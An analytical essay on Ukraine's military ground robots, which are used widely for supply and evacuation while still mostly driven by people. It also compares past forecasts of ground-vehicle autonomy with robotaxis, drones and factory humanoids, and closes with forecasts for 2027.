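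Roman Tkachenko, co-founder of the manufacturer Tencore, told Janes in July that "a very small number" of its robots were in combat roles, though the number of combat missions was growing every month (Rozouvan). Khartiia, whose robots attacked near Hlyboke in 2024, calls logistics their most important role.

Supply work suits remote driving because crews use the same routes repeatedly, the robots are slow anyway, and a load of batteries is usually still useful if it arrives an hour late. In an attack, someone also has to aim the weapon and coordinate with other robots while the enemy shoots at the robots.

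Some armed robots use AI, but mainly for targeting. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, according to the 123rd Brigade, which ran the operation. The robot drove ashore and engaged targets with a machine gun that had AI-assisted targeting. Two years earlier, Ukraine had sent special forces from five military intelligence units to raid the same spit. Bidochko mentions AI only for targeting, so a person may well have been driving the robot.

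### The operator's job

Ihor Shmyryov runs the ground-robot department at Brave1, the cluster that verifies the missions. Shmyryov told UNITED24 Media that "the UGV and operator are working together", with the operator controlling and monitoring the robot remotely and making the key decisions. Borys Drozhak, co-founder of the robot maker RoverTech, calls the company's machines "avatars" because an operator controls them too. Both would probably like to advertise more autonomy if they had it, so their descriptions are more credible.

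In February 2026 John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, gave reporters a similar assessment. He understood that Ukrainians had experimented with autonomous navigation on the ground, but said that making it reliable was especially difficult and "I don't think they're there yet". Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026), which quotes Hardie, adds that a ground robot's operator has to stay in frequent contact with the crews of the drones overhead. The operator would still have to do this if software took over the steering.

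Hardie was not in the army and spoke before the trials of late 2026. By November, self-driving equipment had reached the front, but only in small numbers. Tencore had delivered just over 20 of its AI Kits to combat units and had scheduled another 210, according to Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026). If 20 kits had each driven one mission every day in November, that would have been 600 missions, or about 2% of the month's total. Other companies also supply driving software, but soldiers have kept driving Forterra's Lancers by remote control.

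According to Militarnyi, when the AI Kit is off-road it looks for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles, judges whether the way is passable, and follows a preset procedure if it can't continue. It only has to judge whether an object blocks the path, not whether the object is a fallen tree or a wrecked car. At night and in bad weather it uses a thermal camera. Following tracks is sensible because they are evidence that the ground can hold a vehicle, which is hard to judge from the shape of the surface, but they are also an obvious place for the enemy to lay mines.

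Tencore tested the kit on TerMITs in late August with the 429th Achilles Unmanned Systems Brigade, on the route that took 17 hours. The company's statements about the kit's abilities are hard to reconcile. In November its chief executive, Maksym Vasylchenko, said users mainly rely on it when they lose both the signal and positioning data. Three weeks later, the company said it was still working on movement without an operator, communications or GPS. The current kit may be able to run a short preset procedure in those conditions but unable to finish a long route.

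Vasylchenko also relayed a regiment commander's estimate that the kit had helped save more than 30% of the unit's robots. If that's right, a kit costing up to about $5,600 would pay for itself on a $13,000 TerMIT. But the estimate came from a voice message that the seller described to a journalist, without giving the number of missions or losses behind it. With so few kits at the front, the sample can't have been large.

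### Four operations

Accounts of Ukraine's best-known robot operations are weaker evidence than the monthly totals because most of the details come from one side. None of these accounts describes the robots driving themselves.

Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots in July 2025, according to the 3rd Assault Brigade. It said that FPV drones and robots carrying explosives attacked the Russian fortifications. Another robot was approaching a destroyed dugout when the survivors gave up to avoid being blown up. Aerial drones then led them to Ukrainian lines, and no Ukrainian infantry took part. President Zelenskyy publicised the operation in a 2026 video but gave much less detail than the brigade had. The surrender is plausible, since the soldiers had already come under attack from the air and could see the next explosive coming, but it provides little information about how the robots navigated.

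The Third Army Corps says a single robot with a machine gun held a frontline position for 45 days in late 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) attributes the claim to army officials and describes the robot as remote-controlled. One official, Mykola Zinkevych, said "only the UGV system was present at the position". But the robot received maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in total. Each time, either the robot left the position or people went to it, so it did not simply replace soldiers for six weeks. The job also avoided the main difficulty of driving, because a robot on guard mostly stands still.

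The Atlantic Council article warns against concluding that such robots can replace infantry. When small groups of Russians slip past Ukrainian positions into a town, soldiers still have to clear the buildings and hold them.

The evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 has a somewhat better source. Bidochko takes it from a white paper on a NATO lessons-learned site, although the facts presumably came from the Ukrainian side. Commanders had judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon ground robot about 12 kilometres each way to collect a wounded soldier. An FPV drone hit the robot, and it briefly lost its data link, but the soldier survived.

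The Bizon's mission took 12 hours. If that includes the return trip, the robot averaged 2 kilometres an hour, less than half of walking pace. At a steady 10 kilometres an hour, the trip would have taken under two and a half hours. The robot could have lost time waiting for Russian drones to leave, steering slowly between mines or trying to reconnect. Self-driving software would help with only some of these delays, but it could have given the operator a rest.

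The assault by 28 armed robots near Lyman, which Axe described in November 2026, is the least certain of the four. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* traces the number to Russian Telegram channels, which attributed the attack to Ukraine's Third Army Corps. The channels reported two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight that were meant to explode at the Russian positions. They said Russian forces repelled the attack. Russian channels have reason to claim a victory and to exaggerate the size of the attack, but they also called it a worrying development, which they seem unlikely to have invented.

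Defense Express calls the armed carriers remotely operated. If all 28 robots moved at once, the attack would have needed about 28 drivers, plus crews for any drones overhead, all following one plan. A supply unit can send its robots out one by one with a few drivers. The lack of autonomy therefore probably hurts a massed attack more than supply work, though Axe attributes the defeat to Russian drones, which could have destroyed self-driving robots too.

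### Russian ground robots

Russia says it has also tried an attack with robots alone. Axe (2025), in *One Robot Detonates, Another Fires Grenades*, describes the operation, by a Russian airborne brigade in the Zaporizhzhia region. A small wheeled robot reportedly blew up at the Ukrainian position, a tracked Kuryer with an automatic grenade launcher fired at the survivors, and a second Kuryer laid mines to stop a counterattack. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robots, said no footage of the attack was public. Axe notes that there is also no public footage of Khartiia's attack near Hlyboke a year earlier, although there is footage of later Ukrainian robot-only attacks.

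Defense One says Russia's ground robots occasionally evacuate the wounded but don't take positions. That probably understates how much Russia uses them. According to Vivdych, Ukraine claims to have hit thousands of them in 2026 and says the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. Ukraine's counts are inconsistent, but if the claim is even roughly right, Russia has come to depend on ground robots for supplies as well.

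### The route scanned in advance

The most detailed Ukrainian report of self-driving comes from the Lava regiment of the National Guard's Khartiia corps. The regiment announced on 28 October 2026 that it had used a ground robot for a supply mission in the Kharkiv region, and Mukhina wrote a month later about what seems to be the same drive. The operator steered for only 1.4 of the drive's 20 kilometres.

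Before the supply robot set out, a separate ground robot drove the route and scanned it with lidar to make a three-dimensional model, according to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026). The supply robot then followed the model and used its cameras to look for the road, its edges and any obstacles. The software decided how to manoeuvre. Militarnyi reports that the operator could still adjust the route and set the speed for individual sections, so even the 93% that the software drove included some human choices.

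The robot's operator took over just before thick vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). Research vehicles also have trouble with vegetation, and scanning the route in advance doesn't help much because the lidar has the same trouble during the scan.

The reports mention only one stretch of manual driving. If there were no others, the robot needed one intervention in 20 kilometres, while the best research vehicles in the 2026 trials needed one about every 1.4 kilometres. The Ukrainian robot had the advantage of a map and a road to follow, but this is still a good result for a real supply mission near the front.

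The route was probably much easier than most. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said difficult terrain and barriers currently limit the software to handling 20–30% of typical routes by itself, on average. InternetUA's wording could mean that it can drive that share of an average route or that it can complete that share of all routes, but both are far below 93%. Kopach was also quoted in October as saying that autonomous ground systems were ready for real combat conditions, which fits with his estimate only if he meant ready for selected routes.

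#### If the route changes

Small changes to the road after the scan shouldn't matter much. If a branch falls onto it, the cameras can detect the branch and the software can steer round it. The robot went round obstacles on the trip. A crater across the whole road is much harder, because the robot would have to leave the scanned strip and find its own way. The operator would then have to take over, if the data link worked there, or send the scanning robot out again. Rain is also a problem because it can soften the road, and a lidar model contains the road's shape but not its firmness.

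The scan also has to be worth the effort. Suppose an operator drives the scanning robot over all 20 kilometres, and later trips each need 1.4 kilometres of manual driving. If the model stays usable for $n$ supply trips, the average amount of human driving per trip, in kilometres, is

$$h = \frac{20}{n} + 1.4$$

For a single trip, that is 21.4 kilometres, slightly more than driving the supply robot by hand. The average falls to 11.4 kilometres per trip over two trips and 3.4 over ten. Scanning saves driving as soon as a crew uses the route twice, and crews tend to reuse their routes. But the scanning robot has to cross the same dangerous ground, and a new supply route still needs a driver on the first trip.

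#### From driver to dispatcher

Kopach says the system turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher who intervenes only when necessary. A crew that can watch for threats instead of steering may lose fewer robots. That matters because, by Kopach's account, robots on active parts of the front usually last only three or four missions.

The long-term goal is for one operator to supervise several robots. The October mission used one operator for one robot, so the regiment hasn't yet shown that the system reduces the number of people needed. An operator who can watch for drones while supervising one robot may not be able to do so with four.

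The regiment wants to try the software on evacuations next. Supplies were a sensible place to start because a driving mistake puts only a robot and its cargo at risk, not a wounded soldier. Lava worked with the German company Apex.AI and the Ukrainian-Estonian firm Farsight Vision, and plans to test similar systems from Ukrainian companies.

### How missions multiplied without self-driving

Ukraine quadrupled its monthly supply and evacuation missions by ground robot while people still steered the great majority of the robots. The lack of reliable self-driving software therefore didn't stop its army from using ground robots for supply on a large scale.

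This is less surprising because the work needs few drivers. In November there were about 1,059 missions a day. If each took four hours, that was around 4,200 hours of driving a day, enough work for about 530 drivers on eight-hour shifts, or 1,060 people if each driver had a navigator. The real number is higher, because some missions take far longer than four hours and the robots also need drone pilots, planners and mechanics. Self-driving software wouldn't replace the mechanics, and even several thousand people would be a small part of Ukraine's armed forces.

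The war also made imperfect robots unusually valuable. A supply robot that often breaks down or loses its link is still worth sending if the alternative is a soldier carrying 40 kilograms through the kill zone. A peacetime army would compare the same robot with a truck and might wait for something better. Ukraine has therefore shown that an army can use ground robots in large numbers without autonomy, but other armies may not accept robots this limited.

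The evidence is much weaker for combat. Attacks make up only two percent of the robots' missions, and the largest one reported apparently failed. Remote driving could be part of the reason for both, but so could the weapons, the robots' vulnerability to drones or the difficulty of holding ground without infantry. Two percent can still be a lot of missions, and because the total is growing rapidly, combat use may be growing even if its share isn't.

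Even with this growth, better autonomy software might have helped crews lose fewer robots and use routes where the data link is too poor for remote driving. The ministry's count doesn't include missions on those routes, such as supply runs through the forests that the 92nd Brigade's robots can't cover, because nobody attempted them.

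## What the gap implies for forecasting autonomy in the physical world

Forecasters have often predicted the spread of ground robots and their autonomy together, but in Ukraine the robots have spread without much autonomy. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Past targets and forecasts

In its defence authorization act for fiscal 2001, the US Congress set a goal that a third of operational deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, be unmanned by 2010, and a third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015 (Laird, *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition*). Some accounts, such as *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), call these targets mandates, but DARPA's *Congressional Mandate* quotes a Senate version of the act that describes the ground target only as "a goal of the Armed Forces".

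The same text specifies "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a tank that a soldier steered with a joystick would have counted. The military could therefore have met this fielding target without any progress in off-road autonomy.

The military missed the ground-vehicle target by a wide margin. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. But the military missed the aircraft goal too. The Navy's experimental X-47B, probably the closest thing to an uncrewed deep-strike jet, didn't fly until 2011, even though autopilots were already good and, by Laird's account, the Pentagon planned to give aircraft 93% of its fiscal 2010 budget for unmanned systems. A missed fielding target is therefore weak evidence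 about how hard it is to automate the steering.

Officials and contractors were confident at first. In Nextgov's *Common ground for unmanned vehicles* (2003), A. Michael Andrews, a senior Army research official, said that Future Combat Systems would take the Army past the target by the end of the decade, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. In Route Fifty's *No drivers wanted* (2005), Scott Myers, the president of General Dynamics Robotic Systems, put ground vehicles "probably two to three years away" relative to unmanned aircraft, but they are still behind twenty-one years later. Successful demonstrations had encouraged this optimism. NIST wrote that a decade of progress in developing and demonstrating self-driving vehicles had persuaded the Pentagon to plan for intelligent robotic vehicles on the battlefield by 2010.

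Forecasts for aircraft were also optimistic, but less so. In a 2005 plan, the Pentagon expected some uncrewed aircraft to be "near-sentient" and capable of air-to-air combat within two decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005). The Air Force's uncrewed jets practised air combat tactics in November 2026, about a year later than forecast, but they were still in testing.

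The National Research Council's 2002 study was more careful. Its chapter *Operational and Technical Requirements* explains that the committee could find no specific Army requirements to assess, so it invented four vehicles. It then estimated when the technology for each would reach readiness level 6, meaning that it had worked in a relevant environment.

| Vehicle | Task | Committee's date | Position in late 2026 |
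|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Search buildings and tunnels by remote control | 2005 | Similar robots in wide use for two decades |
| Donkey | Carry supplies along a leader's trail at up to 40 km/h | 2009 | Prototypes and limited use |
| Wingman | Scout and fight alongside crewed vehicles at up to 100 km/h | 2015 | Army stopped its closest equivalent in 2025 |
| Hunter-Killer | Find and attack targets as a team of robots at up to 120 km/h | 2025 | Nothing close |

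The committee got the order right, and its date for the teleoperated Searcher was about right too. Similar ground robots had responded to over 11,000 roadside-bomb incidents by October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*. The forecast dates were less accurate for vehicles that had to do more for themselves. The Army began fitting trucks with leader-follower kits eight years after the date forecast for the Donkey, and DARPA's RACER buggies had reached only about half the Wingman's speed by late 2023.

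The committee had called its dates the most optimistic, since they assumed that the Army would fill every technical gap on time. They were closer to earliest possible dates than to predictions, so counting all the delay as error would be unfair. But readers who took the chart as a schedule would have been badly misled.

The committee's warnings were more accurate than its projected dates. It rightly doubted that the technology for follower vehicles would be ready by 2006, when Future Combat Systems needed it. It also pointed out that rudimentary uncrewed aircraft had taken more than 40 years to develop in a much simpler environment. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle first drove itself along a road in 1985, so the same 40 years would have ended in 2025, around the time RACER finished and Ukraine began testing self-driving kits at the front. This crude comparison was a better guide to the timing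 than the detailed roadmap, though that may be partly luck.

In 2018, Mick Ryan, an Australian major general who has since retired, made two forecasts that illustrate why fielding and autonomy need separate predictions. In *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces*, Ryan (2018) called it a near certainty that ground forces would employ tens of thousands of robots by mid-century. Ukraine ordered over 22,000 in seven months of 2026, so this forecast is coming true more than two decades early.

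The other forecast was that a capable battlegroup in 2030 might have only 250–300 soldiers and several thousand robots. Small Wars Journal's *Our New Model Robot Armies* compares this with a battlegroup of about 1,200 soldiers at the time. Breaking Defense quotes Ryan as explaining that each soldier might control a small fleet of ground and air systems. If there were 3,000 robots and each needed its own operator, 275 soldiers could use fewer than a tenth of them at once. The forecast therefore depends on autonomy, and with four years left it looks unlikely to come true.

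Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, looked back on the earlier report in October and found that things had changed "even faster than I anticipated". That is a fair description of the growth in the number of robots and the range of jobs they do. But Ryan also notes that the vehicles in Ukraine's robot attack of December 2024 needed human operators, and such vehicles mostly still do.

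Some newer forecasts are hard to score. In Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024), Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same fraction as Congress had in 2000. But a third of the military could mean a third of its vehicles, personnel or missions, which would be very different outcomes.

### The arithmetic of a 20-kilometre trip

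Suppose a robot needs human help once every $m$ kilometres on average, and each kilometre is equally risky whatever happened before it. The chance that it drives $d$ kilometres without an intervention is

$$P = e^{-d/m}$$

For a 20-kilometre supply trip, this gives:

| Average distance per intervention | Chance of no intervention | Interventions in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 km | About 1 in 1.6 million | 14,300 |
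| 10 km | 14% | 2,000 |
| 100 km | 82% | 200 |
| 1,000 km | 98% | 20 |

The top row is roughly the best result from the off-road research trials of 2026. A vehicle that improved sevenfold on that result would finish only 14% of trips alone. Another tenfold improvement would raise that share to 82%. Someone who tracked only the share of completed trips would see almost no change for years and then a sudden jump, even if the software had improved at a steady rate.

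Distance per intervention is a better number to extrapolate. It has to double about six times to get from 1.4 kilometres to 100. That takes about six years if it doubles every year and about two years if it doubles every four months. The 2026 trials aren't comparable enough to be used to determine which rate is closer.

#### When failures are not independent

Failures tend to cluster. If vehicles made 100 trips of 20 kilometres and needed 200 interventions, they would average one every 10 kilometres. If the interventions fell at random, about 14 trips would need no help. If 80 of the routes were easy and all 200 interventions happened on the other 20, then 80 trips would need no help. An army could automate those easy routes immediately, even though the average distance per intervention would still be 10 kilometres. This is a reason to expect autonomy to arrive route by route, as it has in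 Khartiia's trials.

Clustering also makes remote help harder to organise. A thaw can soften every road in a region on the same morning, and a jammer can stop several robots at once. An army with enough operators for an average day would have far too few on a day like that. The ground where a robot is most likely to need help may also have a bad radio link, which would prevent an operator from helping.

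An enemy makes autonomy harder because it can look for ways to make robots fail and use them repeatedly. If a strand of wire across a track stops one robot, the enemy will soon string wire across other tracks. Average results from peacetime trials are little help in predicting such failures.

#### Why a demonstration can be years early

A robot that needs human help once every 10 kilometres on average has a 90% chance of finishing a one-kilometre demonstration without it. It has a 14% chance of finishing a 20-kilometre run without help, so a team that makes ten attempts has about a 77% chance of filming at least one. The video would be genuine, but most supply trips of that length would still need a human.

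A single long drive also leaves the average distance between interventions very uncertain. Khartiia's robot apparently needed one intervention in 20 kilometres. If interventions occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 4 kilometres to nearly 800. A team would need to drive roughly 300 kilometres without an intervention to be 95% confident that the average was at least 100 kilometres, and roughly 3,000 to be as confident that it was at least 1,000.

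Organisers usually choose the conditions as well. The National Research Council committee warned that technology could look fairly advanced in good weather on known terrain, with the difficult obstacles removed and no enemy, but be much less ready for combat. It also allowed two years for engineering, integration and testing after the technology was ready, but the delay has been much longer in practice. Stanford's car Stanley won the desert race in 2005, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020. DARPA wrote in January 2026 that the promise of the Grand Challenge was being fulfilled "20 years later".

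### What predicts the speed of progress

Several features of a job seem to affect how quickly machines can take it over. One is clutter, the number and variety of things the machine has to avoid or understand. Another is the severity of failures, because serious failures make people cautious about releasing a machine, while minor ones let developers learn quickly. If the machine can stop safely, many potential accidents become delays. Data from use helps developers find and fix rare problems, while an adversary creates new ones.

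A teleoperated fallback can either speed up or slow down the adoption of autonomy. Companies can deploy a good but imperfect machine sooner if an operator can take over when it fails. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in C4ISRNET in 2016 that ground vehicles would always need such a fallback, because a stuck vehicle must be able to signal for help. But if remote control works well enough for the whole job, as it does on many Ukrainian supply routes, the user has less reason to pay for autonomy.

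The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Machine | Clutter | Cost of a failure | Safe to stop? | Remote fallback | Data from autonomous use | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at 300 metres | Very low | Lost aircraft | No, but it can circle | Usually good | Little needed | Jamming, air defences |
| Robotaxi | High but regular | Injury or death | Usually | Good | Very large | None |
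| Camera drone in a wood | High | Broken drone | Yes, it can hover | Good | Moderate | None |
| Factory humanoid | Low to moderate | Stopped line or injury | Usually, if it doesn't fall | Good | Small but growing | None |
| Supply robot in Ukraine | High and irregular | Lost robot and cargo | Often not | Patchy | Very small | Constant |

The supply robot rates badly in nearly every column. Suppose each stop for help carries a 5% chance that a drone destroys the robot. A robot that stops 14 times on a trip has a 49% chance of surviving, compared with 95% for one that stops once. A robotaxi company can tolerate many more stops because a stop on a city street is only a nuisance.

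#### Robotaxis

Waymo was driving about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter in October 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, its fleet drives as far in 40 seconds as the RACER vehicles did in all of Experiment 3. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas.

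*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed the state regulator's figures for the third quarter. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California and had 201 collisions, including minor ones, or 6.0 per million miles. Its cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles (330 kilometres).

Robotaxis therefore still need help occasionally, but the service works anyway. At one assistance stop per 330 kilometres, a 20-kilometre trip has a 94% chance of needing no help. The cars stopped for assistance about 800 times for every collision, so they apparently respond to most difficulties by requesting help. An army could also use robots long before they averaged 1,000 kilometres between interventions, if it had somewhere safe for them to wait and a communications link that worked there.

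Robotaxis also started slowly and then expanded suddenly. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took about 11 years to launch publicly. In October 2026 it was opening nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But failures across its fleet aren't independent either. Hubbard notes that the company stopped all freeway driving for more than two months in 2026, which affected every car at once.

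Robotaxis are far ahead of military supply robots, even though streets are full of obstacles and a crash can kill someone. Good maps, good data links, vast amounts of driving data and the absence of an enemy seem to outweigh these difficulties, and Alphabet's money must have helped too.

#### Low-flying drones

In 2023 a drone from the University of Zurich beat three human champions on an indoor race course. It had learned mostly in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and it knew the course in advance. Skydio's camera drones fly more slowly but can navigate woods they have never flown through. Both examples fit the idea that autonomy is easier to develop when failures do little harm, although drones can also stop easily by hovering.

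Most FPV drones in Ukraine still have pilots. They cost much less than camera drones and fly through similar clutter, but unlike camera drones, they have to find and hit a target that is trying to hide. Clutter alone is therefore a poor guide to how soon a drone can operate without a pilot, so a forecast also has to specify the task.

#### Factory robots

Factories have used robot arms for decades because engineers keep the arms' surroundings simple. They fence off each arm and deliver every part to the same place, much as a private haul road keeps other traffic away from driverless trucks.

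Humanoid robots are meant to work in places designed for people. Figure, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about 72 an hour. The company's target was to place over 99% of them correctly. At 99%, a robot would make a mistake about every 83 minutes, or seven times in a ten-hour shift. That may be tolerable with a technician nearby, but it is not good enough for an unattended production line. In late 2026, humanoids in factories were still mostly doing trials and narrow jobs like this one.

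The six features predict that humanoids should be well ahead of robotaxis, because a factory has moderate clutter, good communications and no enemy, but humanoids are behind. One reason is probably that the features describe the surroundings and leave out the difficulty of the movement itself. A car has steering, an accelerator and brakes, while a humanoid has dozens of joints and has to handle objects that slip or bend. Humanoids also have much less experience to learn from.

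With six features and only a handful of machines, an analyst can easily choose weights afterwards that reproduce the known ranking. A better test is to use the features to predict something that hasn't happened yet. DARPA expects companies to adapt RACER's software for farms, mines and construction sites. Those places have rough ground but no enemy, and a stopped vehicle can usually wait for help. If the features are useful, the software should work without drivers there well before it does near a front line.

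### Whether the gap will close

In 2016 William Roper, who ran the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, wanted to start with commercial self-driving technology on roads and add off-road driving when it was ready, C4ISRNET reported. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, warned that the military would leave the road whenever it became dangerous. He called off-road navigation "extremely difficult", and ten years later his caution still looks justified.

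The gap will probably last. Ground vehicles will still have to cross mud, the robots will still be short-lived, and remote control will still be an alternative to autonomy. The enemy will also adapt to whatever the software can do.

Physical testing may be less of an obstacle than people suggest. Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their risk takes an enormous number of miles, but interventions are common enough to measure quickly. Twenty robots driving at 5 kilometres an hour could cover the 3,000 kilometres mentioned earlier in 30 hours each. The developer would have to repeat the test for mud, snow and each new vehicle, but that would take weeks or months rather than decades. Improving the software between tests probably takes longer.

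One reason to expect the gap to close is that RACER's retraining time fell from weeks to a day. General-purpose AI models could also help, since a model trained on a huge range of images and text has a good chance of recognising the barbed wire that RACER's software had no category for. Such models can be slow, and one that takes a second to answer is useless for helping a vehicle travelling at 11 metres per second avoid a rock. Any benefit may therefore reach slow robots first, because a supply robot at walking pace covers less than a metre and a half in that time and could often just pause.

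Ukraine's ground robots are also a potential source of data. If an average mission is about 20 kilometres, they covered 1.8 million kilometres from September to November 2026. That is about a fortieth of Waymo's quarterly distance, but thousands of times more than the RACER experiments covered. People drove most of that distance, and software needs records of human driving to learn a cost map from people's choices. However, many of the robots carry only cameras, and the video that reaches the operator is often poor. Somebody would have to record the video on the robot and recover it before the robot was lost.

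People who forecast AI have recently underestimated how fast it would progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035. The median expert expected it in 2030, but an AI reached that standard in July 2025.

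This may not carry over to vehicles, where the forecasts of 2003 and 2005 erred in the opposite direction. An AI model working on mathematics can easily make millions of attempts, and a checker can often verify each one immediately. A robot gets only one attempt at crossing each patch of mud, and someone may have to recover it afterwards. But some parts of the driving problem, such as recognising objects in images and writing the control software, resemble the areas where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters should probably shorten their estimates for perception and planning by more than those for the whole mission.

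Over the next couple of years, software will most likely take over more of the driving on scanned and repeated routes, while people continue to drive in unfamiliar terrain and in most attacks. Progress would then look slow in the research trials and rapid on Ukraine's supply runs.

### Four questions for 2027

Each forecast has a deadline, a rough probability, and a fairly clear source for the answer. The first two are about fielding, and the others are about autonomy.

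1. Will Ukraine's defence ministry report at least 60,000 logistics and evacuation missions by ground robots in any month up to December 2027? The total would have to grow by about 5% a month from November 2026, close to the recent rise in missions per day. Perhaps 35%, largely because the fighting may stop or the ministry may stop publishing.

2. Will Waymo have at least 20,000 robotaxis on 31 December 2027? Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a news report that this is the company's aim, with 8,000 by the end of 2026. Perhaps 20%, since even the 2026 figure would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

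3. Will Waymo's cars in California need fewer than 2.5 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2027? That would halve the 2026 rate, which Hubbard found was the same in the second and third quarters. Perhaps 35%. Waymo may prefer cars that ask for help too often to cars that ask too rarely.

4. Will anyone publish a trial by the end of 2027 in which uncrewed ground vehicles drive at least 1,000 kilometres off-road, on ground that nobody has scanned for them, with no more than ten interventions? Every human takeover counts, including short ones. Perhaps 15%. It would take roughly a seventyfold improvement on the best published research result of 2026, as well as a developer willing to release the numbers.
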